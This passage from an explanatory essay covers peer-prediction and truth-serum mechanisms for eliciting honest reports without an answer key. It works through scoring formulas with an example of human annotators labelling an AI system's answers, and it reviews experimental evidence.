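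The second experiment asked British students in autumn 2020 whether they had recently been in situations that Covid-19 guidance advised against, such as sharing a lift. A student who answered "true" was betting that more people would answer "true" than in the previous week's survey. Peer betting raised the share of "true" answers by 8 to 11 percentage points on questions about whether something had happened at least once, but made no clear difference on questions about whether it had happened at least twice. Showing students the previous week's figures without the bets had no significant effect.

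Nobody could check these answers, so some of the additional admissions may have been false. A student who expected admissions to rise, perhaps because the bets would encourage them, could win by answering "true" whatever she had done.

Baillon and colleagues cancel all bets if everyone gives the same answer, so complete agreement earns nothing. But near-complete agreement can still earn more than honest reporting. If 99 out of 100 annotators said "sound", each of the 99 would earn 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, more than twice the average of 0.08 for honest reporting. The one who said "flawed" would lose 0.19.

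### The Peer Truth Serum

Miller and colleagues' method also assumes that all annotators with the same signal reach the same belief, and that the company knows what it is. Lehmann considers this unlikely in most real applications. Faltings and colleagues' Peer Truth Serum takes the size of the payments from earlier reports instead. If R(r) is the published share of earlier reports that gave the answer r, then a respondent who reports r receives

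C / R(r) if her peer also reports r, and 0 otherwise,

where C is a positive constant. The company can also add an amount that depends only on the peer's report. As before, this doesn't affect which report is best.

With C = 1 and a published share of 80% "sound", a match on "sound" pays 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and a match on "flawed" pays 1 / 0.2 = 5. An annotator who finds a flaw expects 0.4 × 5 = 2 for reporting it and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 for saying "sound". An annotator who judges the answer sound expects 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06 for saying so and 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 for saying "flawed".

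An annotator who hasn't read the answer expects exactly 1 point from either label, so the company can subtract 1 point from every score and leave her with nothing on average. Honest annotators who read the answer average 1.25 points before the subtraction, so reading is worth 0.25 points. If reading takes a dollar's worth of effort, the company would have to pay $4 per point to cover it. An annotator's pay would then vary by at most $20 between outcomes, compared with $56 under the quadratic score.

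The method makes a weaker assumption about beliefs. Respondents may react to the same signal by different amounts, and the company doesn't need to know how much. But what a respondent observes has to raise the probability she gives to a peer's reporting the same thing by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other report. For an observation x and every other answer y,

Pr(x | x) / Pr(x) > Pr(y | x) / Pr(y),

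where Pr(y | x) is the chance she gives to her peer having observed y after she has observed x. Faltings and colleagues call such beliefs self-predicting. Finding a flaw doubles an annotator's estimate that her peer will say "flawed", from 0.20 to 0.40, and lowers her estimate for "sound" from 0.80 to 0.60. This satisfies the condition even though she still thinks "sound" is more likely.

Respondents must also share a prior that is reasonably close to the published figures. Suppose one annotator finds a flaw in an answer and expects 60% of her peers to say "sound". Another, who has a lower opinion of the AI system, judges the answer sound and also expects 60%. No rule based on their labels can give both a strict reason to be honest, just as when two signals lead to the same beliefs.

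In the annotation example, an annotator does best to report honestly if her peers do, as long as the published share of "sound" is between 60% and 85%. If the company has no earlier reports and starts at 50%, an annotator who has found a flaw expects 1.2 for saying "sound" and 0.8 for reporting the flaw. She therefore does better by lying, but her lie moves the published share closer to the real one. Faltings and colleagues call such reports helpful, and prove that the published shares eventually match the real distribution of observations if respondents' shared prior is on the same side of the published figures as the truth.

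This result concerns what annotators observe and does not correct their mistakes. If 95% of the AI system's answers were sound, annotators would judge only 87.5% of them sound, and the published share would settle at that figure.

Faltings and colleagues tried the idea in several settings. In simulations of a network of privately owned air-pollution sensors, reporting real measurements paid much better than inventing them, and only a majority acting together could cheat the system. On Mechanical Turk, workers who had counted about 100 objects in ten pictures tended to overestimate the number in an eleventh that had only 50. A bonus for uncommon answers removed this bias. On Swissnoise, a public website, the Peer Truth Serum produced forecasts about as accurate as those of a prediction market, on questions such as who would win the 2014 football World Cup. Both groups had incentives, so the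 comparison doesn't show how accurate people would have been without them.

The Peer Truth Serum still has uninformative equilibria. If everyone says "flawed", a lone annotator who says "sound" matches nobody and earns nothing. When the published share of "flawed" reports is 20%, each of the others earns 5, four times the honest average. This advantage shrinks as the false reports enter the published figures. When nearly all earlier reports say "flawed", a match pays only about 1, less than honest annotators would earn, but no annotator can earn more by switching alone. Faltings and colleagues rule out collusion and assume that each respondent takes part only once, which excludes the repeated play of the Halloween game. A company whose annotators label hundreds of answers can't assume that, but it can compare their reports across many answers and so use payment rules under which always giving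 the same label earns nothing.

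## Asking respondents to predict each other: the Bayesian Truth Serum

To pay for labels, a company needs to know how common each label is. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating this from past ratings. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes object that the estimate will be wrong if the earlier raters were dishonest, and that if they were honest without any incentive, the company doesn't need to offer one.

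In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), which asks each respondent for her answer and for a forecast of how many others will give each possible answer. She scores well if her answer is more common than the group predicted and if her forecast is accurate. The scoring uses these forecasts, so the asker doesn't need to know the prior.

### The score

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score for a respondent who chooses answer k as

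log( x(k) / g(k) ) + α Σ x(j) log( p(j) / x(j) ).

Here x(k) is the share of respondents who chose k, and g(k) is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share (found by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and exponentiating the result). p(j) is the share the respondent predicted for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The sum runs over all possible answers.

The term before the plus sign scores her answer. It is positive if the answer is more common than predicted and negative if it is less common. The sum scores her forecast. It is zero if the forecast matches the actual shares and negative otherwise, and she expects to do best by stating the shares she really expects.

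Suppose a large number of annotators read the same AI answer. Those who judge it sound predict that 85% will say "sound", and those who find a flaw predict 60%. With natural logarithms, the labels score as follows:

| | If the answer is sound | If the answer is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "sound" | 90% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "sound" | 82.1% | 69.0% |
| Score for saying "sound" | +0.09 | −0.54 |
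| Share who say "flawed" | 10% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "flawed" | 16.5% | 27.0% |
| Score for saying "flawed" | −0.50 | +0.80 |

An annotator who has found a flaw thinks the answer has a 0.4 chance of being sound. She expects a score of 0.4 × (−0.50) + 0.6 × 0.80 = +0.28 for reporting the flaw and −0.29 for saying "sound". An annotator who has judged the answer sound expects +0.03 for saying so and −0.37 for saying "flawed".

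The company doesn't have to adjust anything when the AI system changes. If 95% of answers were sound, annotators would have an incentive to hide flaws under the earlier rule of 1 point and 3 points. Under BTS, an annotator who found a flaw would still expect +0.17 for reporting it and −0.15 for hiding it, because everyone's forecasts would have changed too.

### Why one's own view is more common than others expect

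The annotator who found a flaw thinks she is in the minority, but she still expects "flawed" to be more common than the average forecast. She expects 40% of the others to have found a flaw and, like her, to predict 40% for "flawed". She expects the remaining 60% to have judged the answer sound and to predict only 15% for "flawed". She therefore expects an average forecast of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%, well below the 40% she expects to answer "flawed". An annotator who judged the answer sound expects 85% of the others to answer "sound" and the average forecast for that answer to be about 81%.

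Each annotator raises her estimate of how many others share her judgement because she treats it as a sample of one from the group, not because she overrates her own opinion. Annotators who judged differently have a different sample, so their estimate is lower.

The answer score also measures how informative a label is. Suppose the answer is flawed. An annotator who judged it sound puts the probability of a flaw at 0.1. If she learned that a colleague had found one, Bayes' rule would raise this to 0.4, a factor of 4. For an annotator who had already found a flaw, the same news would raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, a factor of 1.5. These factors equal the actual share of "flawed" labels divided by each annotator's forecast (0.60 / 0.15 = 4 and 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5). Averaging their logarithms over the 40% of annotators who judged the answer sound and the 60% who found a flaw gives the 0.80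 in the table.

In a large group, a label's score is the average amount by which it would move the other annotators toward the truth if they believed it. This amount is the difference between two logarithmic scores. Because the logarithmic score is proper, an annotator expects to move the others furthest toward the truth by reporting what she observed.

BTS comes closer to rewarding truth than paying for agreement does, even though nobody checks the answer. But the "truth" it rewards is whatever makes the annotators' labels vary together. If the annotators mostly react to confident wording, the score will reward information about the wording.

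### What the score assumes

BTS needs a common prior, many respondents and exchangeable signals. Signals are exchangeable if it doesn't matter who received which one, so a "flawed" label means the same from any annotator. A group that mixes specialists with beginners breaks this assumption, because a specialist who finds no flaw has learned more than a beginner who finds none.

The assumption of a common prior is easy to check, because everyone who gives the same answer should make the same forecast of others' answers. Lehmann found no study that reported doing so, and he points to public data sets in which respondents' priors often differ widely.

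The large group is expensive for a company that buys labels, since many people have to read every answer. With α = 1, the scores add nothing to the total payment, because they sum to zero across the group. The company can pay each annotator a fixed fee and add or subtract their score. If the others read and report honestly, an annotator who doesn't read loses about 0.14 points on average, so about $7 per point would make up for a dollar's worth of reading effort.

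However, honest annotators then average zero, and so do annotators who all ignore the text, say "sound" at random 80% of the time and predict 80%. Answering this way is also an equilibrium, and it saves them the reading. A weight of α = 0.5 would give honest annotators an advantage of about 0.04 points, which is still small compared with the effort of reading. BTS also cannot detect a group that swaps its labels, because the forecasts would be swapped as well.

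### Versions for small groups and different priors

Several later designs also rely on forecasts but relax one of these assumptions:

| Mechanism | Fewest respondents | Possible answers | Common prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | Many, depending on the prior | Any finite number | Needed |
| Robust BTS | 3 | Two | Needed |
| Witkowski and Parkes's before-and-after method | 2 | Two | Not needed |
| Zhang and Chen's knowledge-free mechanism | 3 | Any finite number | Needed |

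BTS can reward lying in a small group. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people who have each tried a product. The product is good with probability 0.7. A good product gives 80% of users a good experience, and a bad product gives 10% of users one. Someone who had a good experience expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting it and +0.30 for claiming a bad experience, even if the other two are honest.

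With only three people, the asker has to estimate the share of good experiences from a single other person's report. The small-sample version of BTS smooths this estimate to one third or two thirds. People who had a good experience predict 76%, so even if all three had a good experience, good experiences look less common than predicted. A larger group fixes this, but the size needed depends on the prior, which the asker doesn't know.

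BTS is also fragile at the extremes. A respondent who predicts 0% for an answer can receive an unboundedly negative score.

In Robust BTS, the company asks each annotator the same two questions and pairs her with two others, a reference and a peer. It takes the reference's forecast of the share of people who will say "sound" and moves it up if the annotator says "sound", or down by the same amount if she says "flawed". The shift is the largest that keeps both possible results between 0 and 1. The company then scores both the shifted forecast and the annotator's own forecast against the peer's label, using a quadratic score that runs from 0 to 1.

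Suppose an annotator has found a flaw. If the reference judged the answer sound and predicted 85%, reporting the flaw changes this prediction to 70%, while labelling the answer sound changes it to 100%. Someone who knew both their judgements would put the chance that the peer says "sound" at exactly 70%. If the reference also found a flaw and predicted 60%, the same two labels give 20% and 100%, and the right figure is 45%. In both cases the honest label gives the closer number. Under a quadratic score, the closer number has the lower expected loss, so honesty gains the annotator 0.15 on average if she found a flaw and about 0.04 if she judged the answer sound.

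No payment under Robust BTS is ever negative. Its main limitation is that it works only for questions with two possible answers.

Witkowski and Parkes's before-and-after method doesn't require annotators to share a common prior. The company asks each annotator to forecast what share of her peers will say "sound", once before she sees the answer and once after. It scores both forecasts and infers her judgement from the change. The method can distinguish the two annotators from the previous section who both expect 60% of their peers to say "sound". The one who found a flaw might have lowered her forecast from 90%, while the one who judged the answer sound might have raised hers from 50%.

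In another version, the second report can be an ordinary label, but the company then has to know a lower bound on how much a judgement changes an annotator's forecast. Both versions require the first report before the respondent has seen anything. A travel site can ask its customers when they book, but a pollster can't reach voters before they have formed an opinion.

Zhang and Chen's knowledge-free mechanism allows more than two answers. Everyone first reports a signal. Each respondent then sees one other person's report and forecasts the reports of everyone else. Her pay depends on the accuracy of her own forecast and of the forecast made by the person who saw her report. If she lies, she misleads that person and lowers her own pay. Zhang and Chen describe this as outsourcing to the respondents a calculation that the asker could not do without knowing the prior.

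Suppose one of three annotators finds a flaw in an answer but reports that it is sound. A second annotator sees her report and forecasts what the third will say. If he judged the answer sound himself, her lie leads him to forecast an 88% chance that the third says "sound", instead of 70%. If he also found a flaw, he forecasts 70% instead of 45%. Under the quadratic score used in the earlier sections, the lie lowers her score by 0.087 points on average.

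The mechanism requires what Zhang and Chen call second-order stochastic relevance. For any two signals a respondent might receive, there must be a colleague with some signal of his own whose forecast of the others would depend on which one she reported. This is slightly stronger than the stochastic relevance that every mechanism needs. It fails, for example, if all the respondents know the same fact for certain. A colleague who sees a false report knows it is wrong and doesn't change his forecast, so lying doesn't reduce the respondent's payment. Simply paying for agreement would work in that case.

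With three annotators and two labels, each forecast is a single number. With ten annotators, each forecast would need 256 probabilities, one for every combination of labels from the other eight, so small groups are more practical.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to determine which answer the asker should believe, without paying anyone for honesty. Under their rule, the asker picks the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects that apply respondents' predictions about each other to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting.

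The rule can find the correct answer even when most respondents are wrong. Suppose 30% of respondents know that Maine is the US state closest to Africa and 70% say Florida. Those who say Maine know they are a minority and predict that 30% of respondents will say Maine, while the rest predict 5%. The average prediction for Maine is 12.5%. Its actual share of 30% is higher, so Maine is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it over the majority's answer.

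The rule assumes that respondents answer honestly. A respondent who wanted Florida to win could answer "Florida" and predict that very few others would give that answer. BTS would penalize that forecast, but the rule alone does not.

In the original experiments, it picked the correct answer more often than majority voting or weighting votes by confidence. Lehmann considers these weak benchmarks. In one later study, it did not significantly beat either method. In three others, it was not much better than simpler alternatives, although the respondents in those studies knew little more than someone guessing at random. A related rule, which chooses the "surprisingly confident" answer, did significantly better.

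### Experiments on people

Testing whether BTS makes people more honest is difficult because researchers usually can't tell who lied. Weaver and Prelec (2013) solved this by asking people which names and terms they recognized, from brands to scientific jargon. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognize one of those was wrong.

Lehmann describes five experiments in which Weaver and Prelec compared BTS with a flat fee. People in the BTS groups claimed to recognize fewer items and were better at spotting the invented ones. In some experiments, people also earned a small amount for every item they claimed to recognize. This produced many more false claims under the flat fee, but BTS removed almost all of the effect.

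The fifth experiment was about generosity. People who had to give up the money donated 44% of their earnings. Those who only said what they would donate said 77%, but the figure fell to 47% in a group that Weaver and Prelec told about the truth-based scoring. A similar study by other researchers found a smaller effect. In that study, 40% of participants voted to donate when the donation was real, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% when it was hypothetical but scored with BTS. Warning people about the tendency to exaggerate worked as well as BTS.

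Frank and colleagues ran much larger tests on Mechanical Turk. They asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and report the results, and paid one cent for every reported head. They told about half the participants that an algorithm from MIT would assess how truthful they were and that the top third would receive a 50-cent bonus. Honest reports would have averaged 50% tails, but tails made up 43% of reported flips without the announcement and 47% with it. Always reporting five heads gained a person only about 2.5 cents on average, far less than the bonus, so many people either didn't believe the announcement or didn't think honesty would put them in the top third.

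In a second test, 3,007 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. BTS again made the reports more honest, though they were still clearly biased upwards. Some participants also saw each option's current score next to it. Their reports came closest to what fair dice would produce, but did not differ statistically significantly from those of the group that saw only the announcement.

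The score itself probably did not cause the improvement. Everyone knows that a fair coin lands on heads half the time, so a person's own flips tell her nothing new about other people's. If the others were honest and she expected them to be, "heads" and "tails" would both score about zero. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others, and took this as support for the assumption behind BTS. But people who inflate their own results may expect others to do the same.

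The best-known use of BTS is a survey of research misconduct, which Prelec and two colleagues published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities to ask whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded anonymously. Every response earned a donation to charity. In one group, the researchers said that the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, as judged by BTS, and linked to Prelec's paper. Four of the ten practices show the range of results:

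| Practice | Admitted, fixed donation | Admitted, donation based on BTS |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of the paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping passed the survey's strict test of statistical significance. The effect was generally larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, where one would expect the most false denials. Across the nine practices other than falsifying data, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%.

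The answer options may have mattered more. In a smaller survey, the same researchers asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0.

Nobody can check whether the additional admissions were true, just as nobody could check the Covid-19 answers in the peer betting experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee. Lehmann also doubts that BTS gave the psychologists a reason to be honest, because the proof behind it assumes that respondents expect each other to be honest. The survey asked the psychologists to estimate how many of their guilty colleagues would admit it, which implies that some would lie.

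Evidence on other questions is mixed. People gave the same reports about their own health, well-being and language skills under BTS as they did for a flat fee. In another study, BTS changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions. Schoenegger and Verheyen followed this up with different questions in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* and, according to Lehmann, found no effect.

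### Does the score matter, or only the promise?

None of these experiments explained the formula to respondents. Prelec acknowledged that the formula was complex and suggested simply assuring people that they would earn the most by telling the truth. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and compares it to the older psychology technique of telling participants that they are connected to a lie detector. In his view, the studies show that the promise works but reveal little about BTS, because a respondent who trusts the promise would behave the same way if the researchers paid her at random.

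In one experiment, however, Weaver and Prelec told participants nothing about honesty and only showed them their scores, which changed after every question. False claims of recognition became less frequent as the survey went on, which suggests that people learned from the score itself. Claiming to know an invented name lowers the score because few others claim to know it, so even someone who has never heard of BTS can notice the pattern. People might not learn the pattern if it were less obvious or if there were fewer questions. Developers who use BTS as a training reward for a language model don't need to tell the model anything about honesty, since training adjusts the model according to the score.

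The promise also isn't always true, because honesty earns the most only if the other respondents are honest and the assumptions hold. Lehmann describes a study of energy price forecasts in which experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, received high scores, while those who predicted 26–50% received negative ones. An expert who honestly expected a rise of 40% would have scored higher by predicting a smaller or larger one. Lehmann warns that people may stop trusting researchers' instructions if such promises become common. Annotators who label answers every day would have many chances to notice that the promise is sometimes false.

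Explaining the payments properly may not solve the problem. *Belief Elicitation* tested a scoring rule on questions with a known answer. When participants received clear information about the incentives, they misreported more than 40% of the time, and only 15% told the truth consistently. So people can misunderstand a rule much simpler than BTS, and knowing the details may even make them less honest.

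The promise may also improve accuracy more than actually paying people for accurate answers does. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* compared BTS with 13 other ways to motivate content raters, including fines for wrong answers, bets on their own accuracy and a personal appeal with a photo. Lehmann reports that raters who received the BTS promise were significantly more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule.

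Designers have also tried to make the mechanism easier to understand. Choice-matching, a variant of BTS, replaces the forecast with a related question that the asker can check. Part of a respondent's reward depends on how well others who gave the same main answer do on the related question. This works only if people who agree on one question also tend to agree on the other.

Researchers in Warsaw used this method to ask residents how much they would pay for new solar panels, with a donation to reforestation as the related question. Only 54% of people thought that support for the two went together, and 25% thought the opposite. Participants also said they understood the survey less well than a control group did.

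The peer betting experiments provide better evidence that people can respond to the payments themselves. Baillon and colleagues explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy, yet participants paid this way worked harder than those paid a flat fee. But the British students who faced the bets reported understanding the survey less well. In a separate study, a very similar betting scheme produced answers no more truthful than simply asking did.

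## Scoring patterns across many tasks

The rules described so far score one answer at a time, so the company needs another source for how often each label normally turns up. If its annotators each label hundreds of similar answers, the company can calculate these frequencies from the labels. If two annotators' labels match more often when they label the same answer than when they label different ones, something in the answers must be making them agree.

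### Subtracting chance agreement

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) turned this idea into a payment rule. Suppose two annotators, Alice and Bob, both label answer 1. Alice also labels answer 2, and Bob labels answer 3. Alice earns 1 point if their labels for answer 1 match, and loses 1 point if her label for answer 2 matches his label for answer 3. The deduction measures how often they would agree without reading the same text. The company repeats this for every answer they share.

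In the annotation example, two honest annotators agree 76% of the time when they label the same answer. When they label different answers, they both say "sound" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both say "flawed" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. They therefore earn an average of 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 points per answer. Annotators who always say "sound" agree every time in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Annotators who label at random also earn 0 on average, even if they say "sound" 80% of the time.

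Each of Alice's labels is compared once with Bob's label for the same answer and once with his label for a different answer. Her expected gain from a label is therefore the chance that Bob gives it to this answer, minus the chance that he gives it to an unrelated one. If she has found a flaw, she expects to gain 0.20 by reporting it and to lose 0.20 by hiding it. This is the same as in Baillon and colleagues' peer betting, but the company no longer has to announce an expected share.

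The company also doesn't have to adjust the payments to keep honest reporting worthwhile when the AI system improves. If 95% of answers were sound, Alice would still gain 0.095 by reporting a flaw and lose 0.095 by hiding it. But the reward for reading shrinks because there is less to find out. It falls from 0.08 points per answer to 0.024 if 95% of answers are sound, and to 0.005 if 99% are. To cover a dollar's worth of reading per answer, the company would have to pay $12.50 per point originally, about $42 at 95% and about $200 at 99%.

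Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Annotators may differ in ability, as long as each is at least as accurate as a coin toss when making an effort. If all the annotators swap the labels, they still earn the same 0.08. But if there is some chance, however small, that the peer is a trusted person who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the company doesn't know who the trusted people are.

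Under this rule, the company in effect pays Alice to label an answer by whether it seems better or worse than average. Suppose she has vague doubts about an answer and thinks it has a 0.75 chance of being sound. She expects Bob to say "sound" with probability 0.775, which is below the usual 0.80, so she does better to say "flawed" even though she thinks the answer is probably sound. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies respondents like her, whose impressions are finer than the form allows, and finds that useful equilibria are more robust under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule than under plain output agreement.

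### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, subtracting chance agreement may no longer make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the form distinguishes minor flaws from serious ones, and honest annotators produce these tallies for 100 answers:

| | Second says "sound" | Second says "minor flaw" | Second says "serious flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says "sound" | 55 | 4 | 1 |
| First says "minor flaw" | 4 | 20 | 6 |
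| First says "serious flaw" | 1 | 6 | 3 |

An annotator who finds a serious flaw expects her peer to say "serious" with probability 0.30, compared with the usual 0.10, so she gains 0.20 by saying it herself. But she expects her peer to say "minor" with probability 0.60, compared with the usual 0.30, so she gains more, 0.30, by calling the flaw minor.

In 2016 Victor Shnayder and colleagues proposed a rule called correlated agreement. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that it generalizes Dasgupta and Ghosh's idea to any finite number of signals. The company gives a point for every pair of labels that occurs on the same answer more often than chance would predict, even if the two labels differ. "Minor" with "serious" earns a point because the pair occurs 6 times in 100, while chance alone would produce it 3 times. The company then subtracts the points that the same labels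 would earn on different answers.

The annotator who found a serious flaw now expects 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 points whether she calls it serious or minor. This removes her reason to play it down without giving her one to report its severity accurately. In this example, the rule only rewards telling flawed answers from sound ones. The Peer Truth Serum would do better here, because finding a serious flaw triples the expected share of "serious" labels but only doubles the expected share of "minor" ones.

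To use correlated agreement, the company has to know which labels go together or learn it from reports on many answers.

### Why distorting a report cannot help

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a general account of why such rules work. They propose paying each annotator the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, which measures how far the table of joint reports departs from what chance would produce. In the annotation example, chance would give 64, 16, 16 and 4 in 100, while honest annotators produce 68, 12, 12 and 8. Adding up the excesses over chance gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. The best-known measure is Shannon's,

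Σ P(x, y) log[ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

where P(x, y) is the probability that one annotator reports x and the other y, P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of each report on its own, and the sum runs over all pairs of labels. With natural logarithms, it comes to 0.028 for honest annotators.

The key property of these measures is the data processing inequality. Alice's judgement carries some information about Bob's label because they read the same answer. If she then merges categories, changes some of her judgements at random or ignores them all, she adds nothing new about the answer, so her report can carry less information about Bob's label than her judgements did, but never more. If she calls half of the flaws she finds "sound", for example, Shannon's measure falls from 0.028 to 0.012, and the excess over chance from 0.08 to 0.04.

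If the company could pay exactly the mutual information, honesty would earn Alice at least as much as any other strategy, whatever Bob did. Theorists call such a rule dominantly truthful. The definition in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) also requires honesty to earn strictly more than uninformative reports when the others are honest, since a flat fee would otherwise qualify. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is not dominantly truthful, because if Bob swaps his labels, an honest Alice earns −0.08 and would do better to swap hers too. If she were paid the mutual information, she would have no reason to follow him, because swapping labels does not change it. This also means the company could not use mutual information to detect a swap.

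Kong and Schoenebeck also fit earlier mechanisms into this account. If the company uses Miller and colleagues' method with a logarithmic score and pays only for the improvement over the prior, honest annotators' average payment equals Shannon's mutual information.

Mutual information is difficult to measure, and Kong and Schoenebeck assume a very large number of questions. With a fixed number, the average payment under any rule is a polynomial in the probabilities in the table. Shannon's formula contains logarithms, so no such rule can pay exactly the mutual information on average. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) uses the link with polynomials to show, among other results, that if two respondents' signals have different numbers of possible values, no dominantly truthful rule with a finite number of tasks can give both of them meaningful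 payments.

### The determinant score

Yuqing Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) avoids the logarithms by using the determinant of the table as the score. For two labels, the determinant is the product of the two cells where the annotators agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree. Honest annotators score 0.68 × 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04. If Alice always says "sound", both cells for her "flawed" labels are 0, so the determinant is 0. Researchers have since applied this score to language models.

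Distorting reports cannot increase the size of the determinant. Any strategy for turning judgements into reports can be written as a table of probabilities, and using it multiplies the original determinant by the determinant of that table, which lies between −1 and 1. Hiding half of the flaws has a determinant of 0.5, so it reduces the original determinant to 0.02. With two labels, only reporting honestly and always swapping the labels preserve the determinant's size.

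The company splits the answers into two groups, makes a table of the annotators' joint labels for each group, and pays the product of the two tables' determinants. If one annotator has swapped her labels, both determinants change sign and the product stays the same. With C possible labels, the method needs 2C answers, so four are enough when the labels are "sound" and "flawed".

Pay based on only four answers is erratic, however. With two answers in a group, the determinant is 1 if the annotators agree on which is sound and which is flawed, −1 if they each call a different one flawed, and 0 otherwise. Honest annotators would receive nothing 98% of the time, win a point 1.3% of the time and lose one 0.6% of the time. They would average 0.0064 points for the four answers, so the company would have to pay $625 per point to give them an average of $1 for each answer they read. More answers in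 each group make the pay steadier.

The guarantee also depends on annotators treating every answer the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob see the four answers in the same order and label them "sound", "flawed", "sound", "flawed" without reading them. If the first two answers form one group and the last two form the other, they earn a full point every time, about 156 times the honest average. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) finds that when annotators can coordinate their reports across tasks, honesty is still an equilibrium of Kong's mechanism but is no longer dominant. The company can prevent this particular trick by shuffling the answers for each annotator.

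### Correcting for the peers' mistakes

The rules above all measure how Alice's labels relate to Bob's. Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu and Chen (2018) introduced in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, are meant to score her against the truth. The company uses Bob's label in place of the missing answer key and corrects for how often he is wrong.

Suppose the company knows that Bob calls 10% of sound answers flawed and 40% of flawed answers sound. Alice states her probability that the answer is sound. Let S₁ be the score that a proper scoring rule would give her if the answer were sound, and S₀ the score if it were flawed. The company pays her

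1.2 S₁ − 0.2 S₀ if Bob says "sound", and 1.8 S₀ − 0.8 S₁ if he says "flawed".

If the answer is sound, Bob says so 90% of the time, and her average pay is 0.9 × (1.2 S₁ − 0.2 S₀) + 0.1 × (1.8 S₀ − 0.8 S₁) = S₁. If it is flawed, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.6 gives S₀. On average, she is paid as if the company had the answer key. In general, if e₁ is the share of sound answers that the peer calls flawed and e₀ the share of flawed answers that he calls sound, the payments are

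[(1 − e₀) S₁ − e₁ S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) for "sound", and

[(1 − e₁) S₀ − e₀ S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) for "flawed".

An annotator who has judged an answer sound therefore does best by stating 0.9, her belief about the answer, rather than 0.85, her forecast of what a peer will say. The correction makes her pay more variable. Stating 0.9 would earn 0.98 or −0.62 under the quadratic score with an answer key, but with the correction it earns 1.30 or −1.90, depending on what Bob says.

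*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2022) shows that the company can estimate the error rates without knowing which answers are sound. It gives each answer to at least three annotators and counts how often a given annotator calls an answer sound, how often two both do, and how often all three do. In the annotation example, the figures are 80%, 68% and 59.6%. Only two explanations fit these figures. Either 80% of the answers are sound and annotators make mistakes at the rates described, or only 20% are sound and annotators call 90% of the flawed answers and 40% of the sound ones sound. The company can choose between these explanations if it knows whether more than half of the answers are sound. Measuring agreement among four or more annotators would not help it choose.

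With enough annotators and answers, Alice's best strategy is to state her real belief, whatever her peers do. This holds as long as each peer treats all answers alike, the peers' reports carry some information, and their mistakes are independent of each other given the true answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of yes-or-no questions from two forecasting competitions and a series of MIT studies, with between 20 and 3,086 people per set. They calculated a surrogate score for each person using only other people's predictions, then compared it with the person's real Brier score, a measure of accuracy. The correlation between the two was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 sets, and four rival methods, including correlated agreement and the determinant, reached that level less often. Of the people the surrogate score placed in the top 10%, 40% were in the top 10% by real score. The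 surrogate score understated people's errors by about 20%, but a constant factor could largely correct this.

The advantage of surrogate scores shrank when Liu and colleagues kept only four or five predictions per question. Surrogate scores still correlated above 0.5 with real accuracy in more than half of the sets, which was true of no other method. But a simpler method, which scores each prediction against an adjusted average of everyone's predictions, reached very high correlations more often.

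The competitions were a favourable setting for the method, because the majority was right on at least 86% of the questions. The people in all 14 sets had also made their predictions before anyone calculated a surrogate score, so they had no reason to influence it. The method seems to measure accuracy well when people aren't trying to raise their scores, but annotators whose pay depended on it might answer differently.

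### What the methods assume

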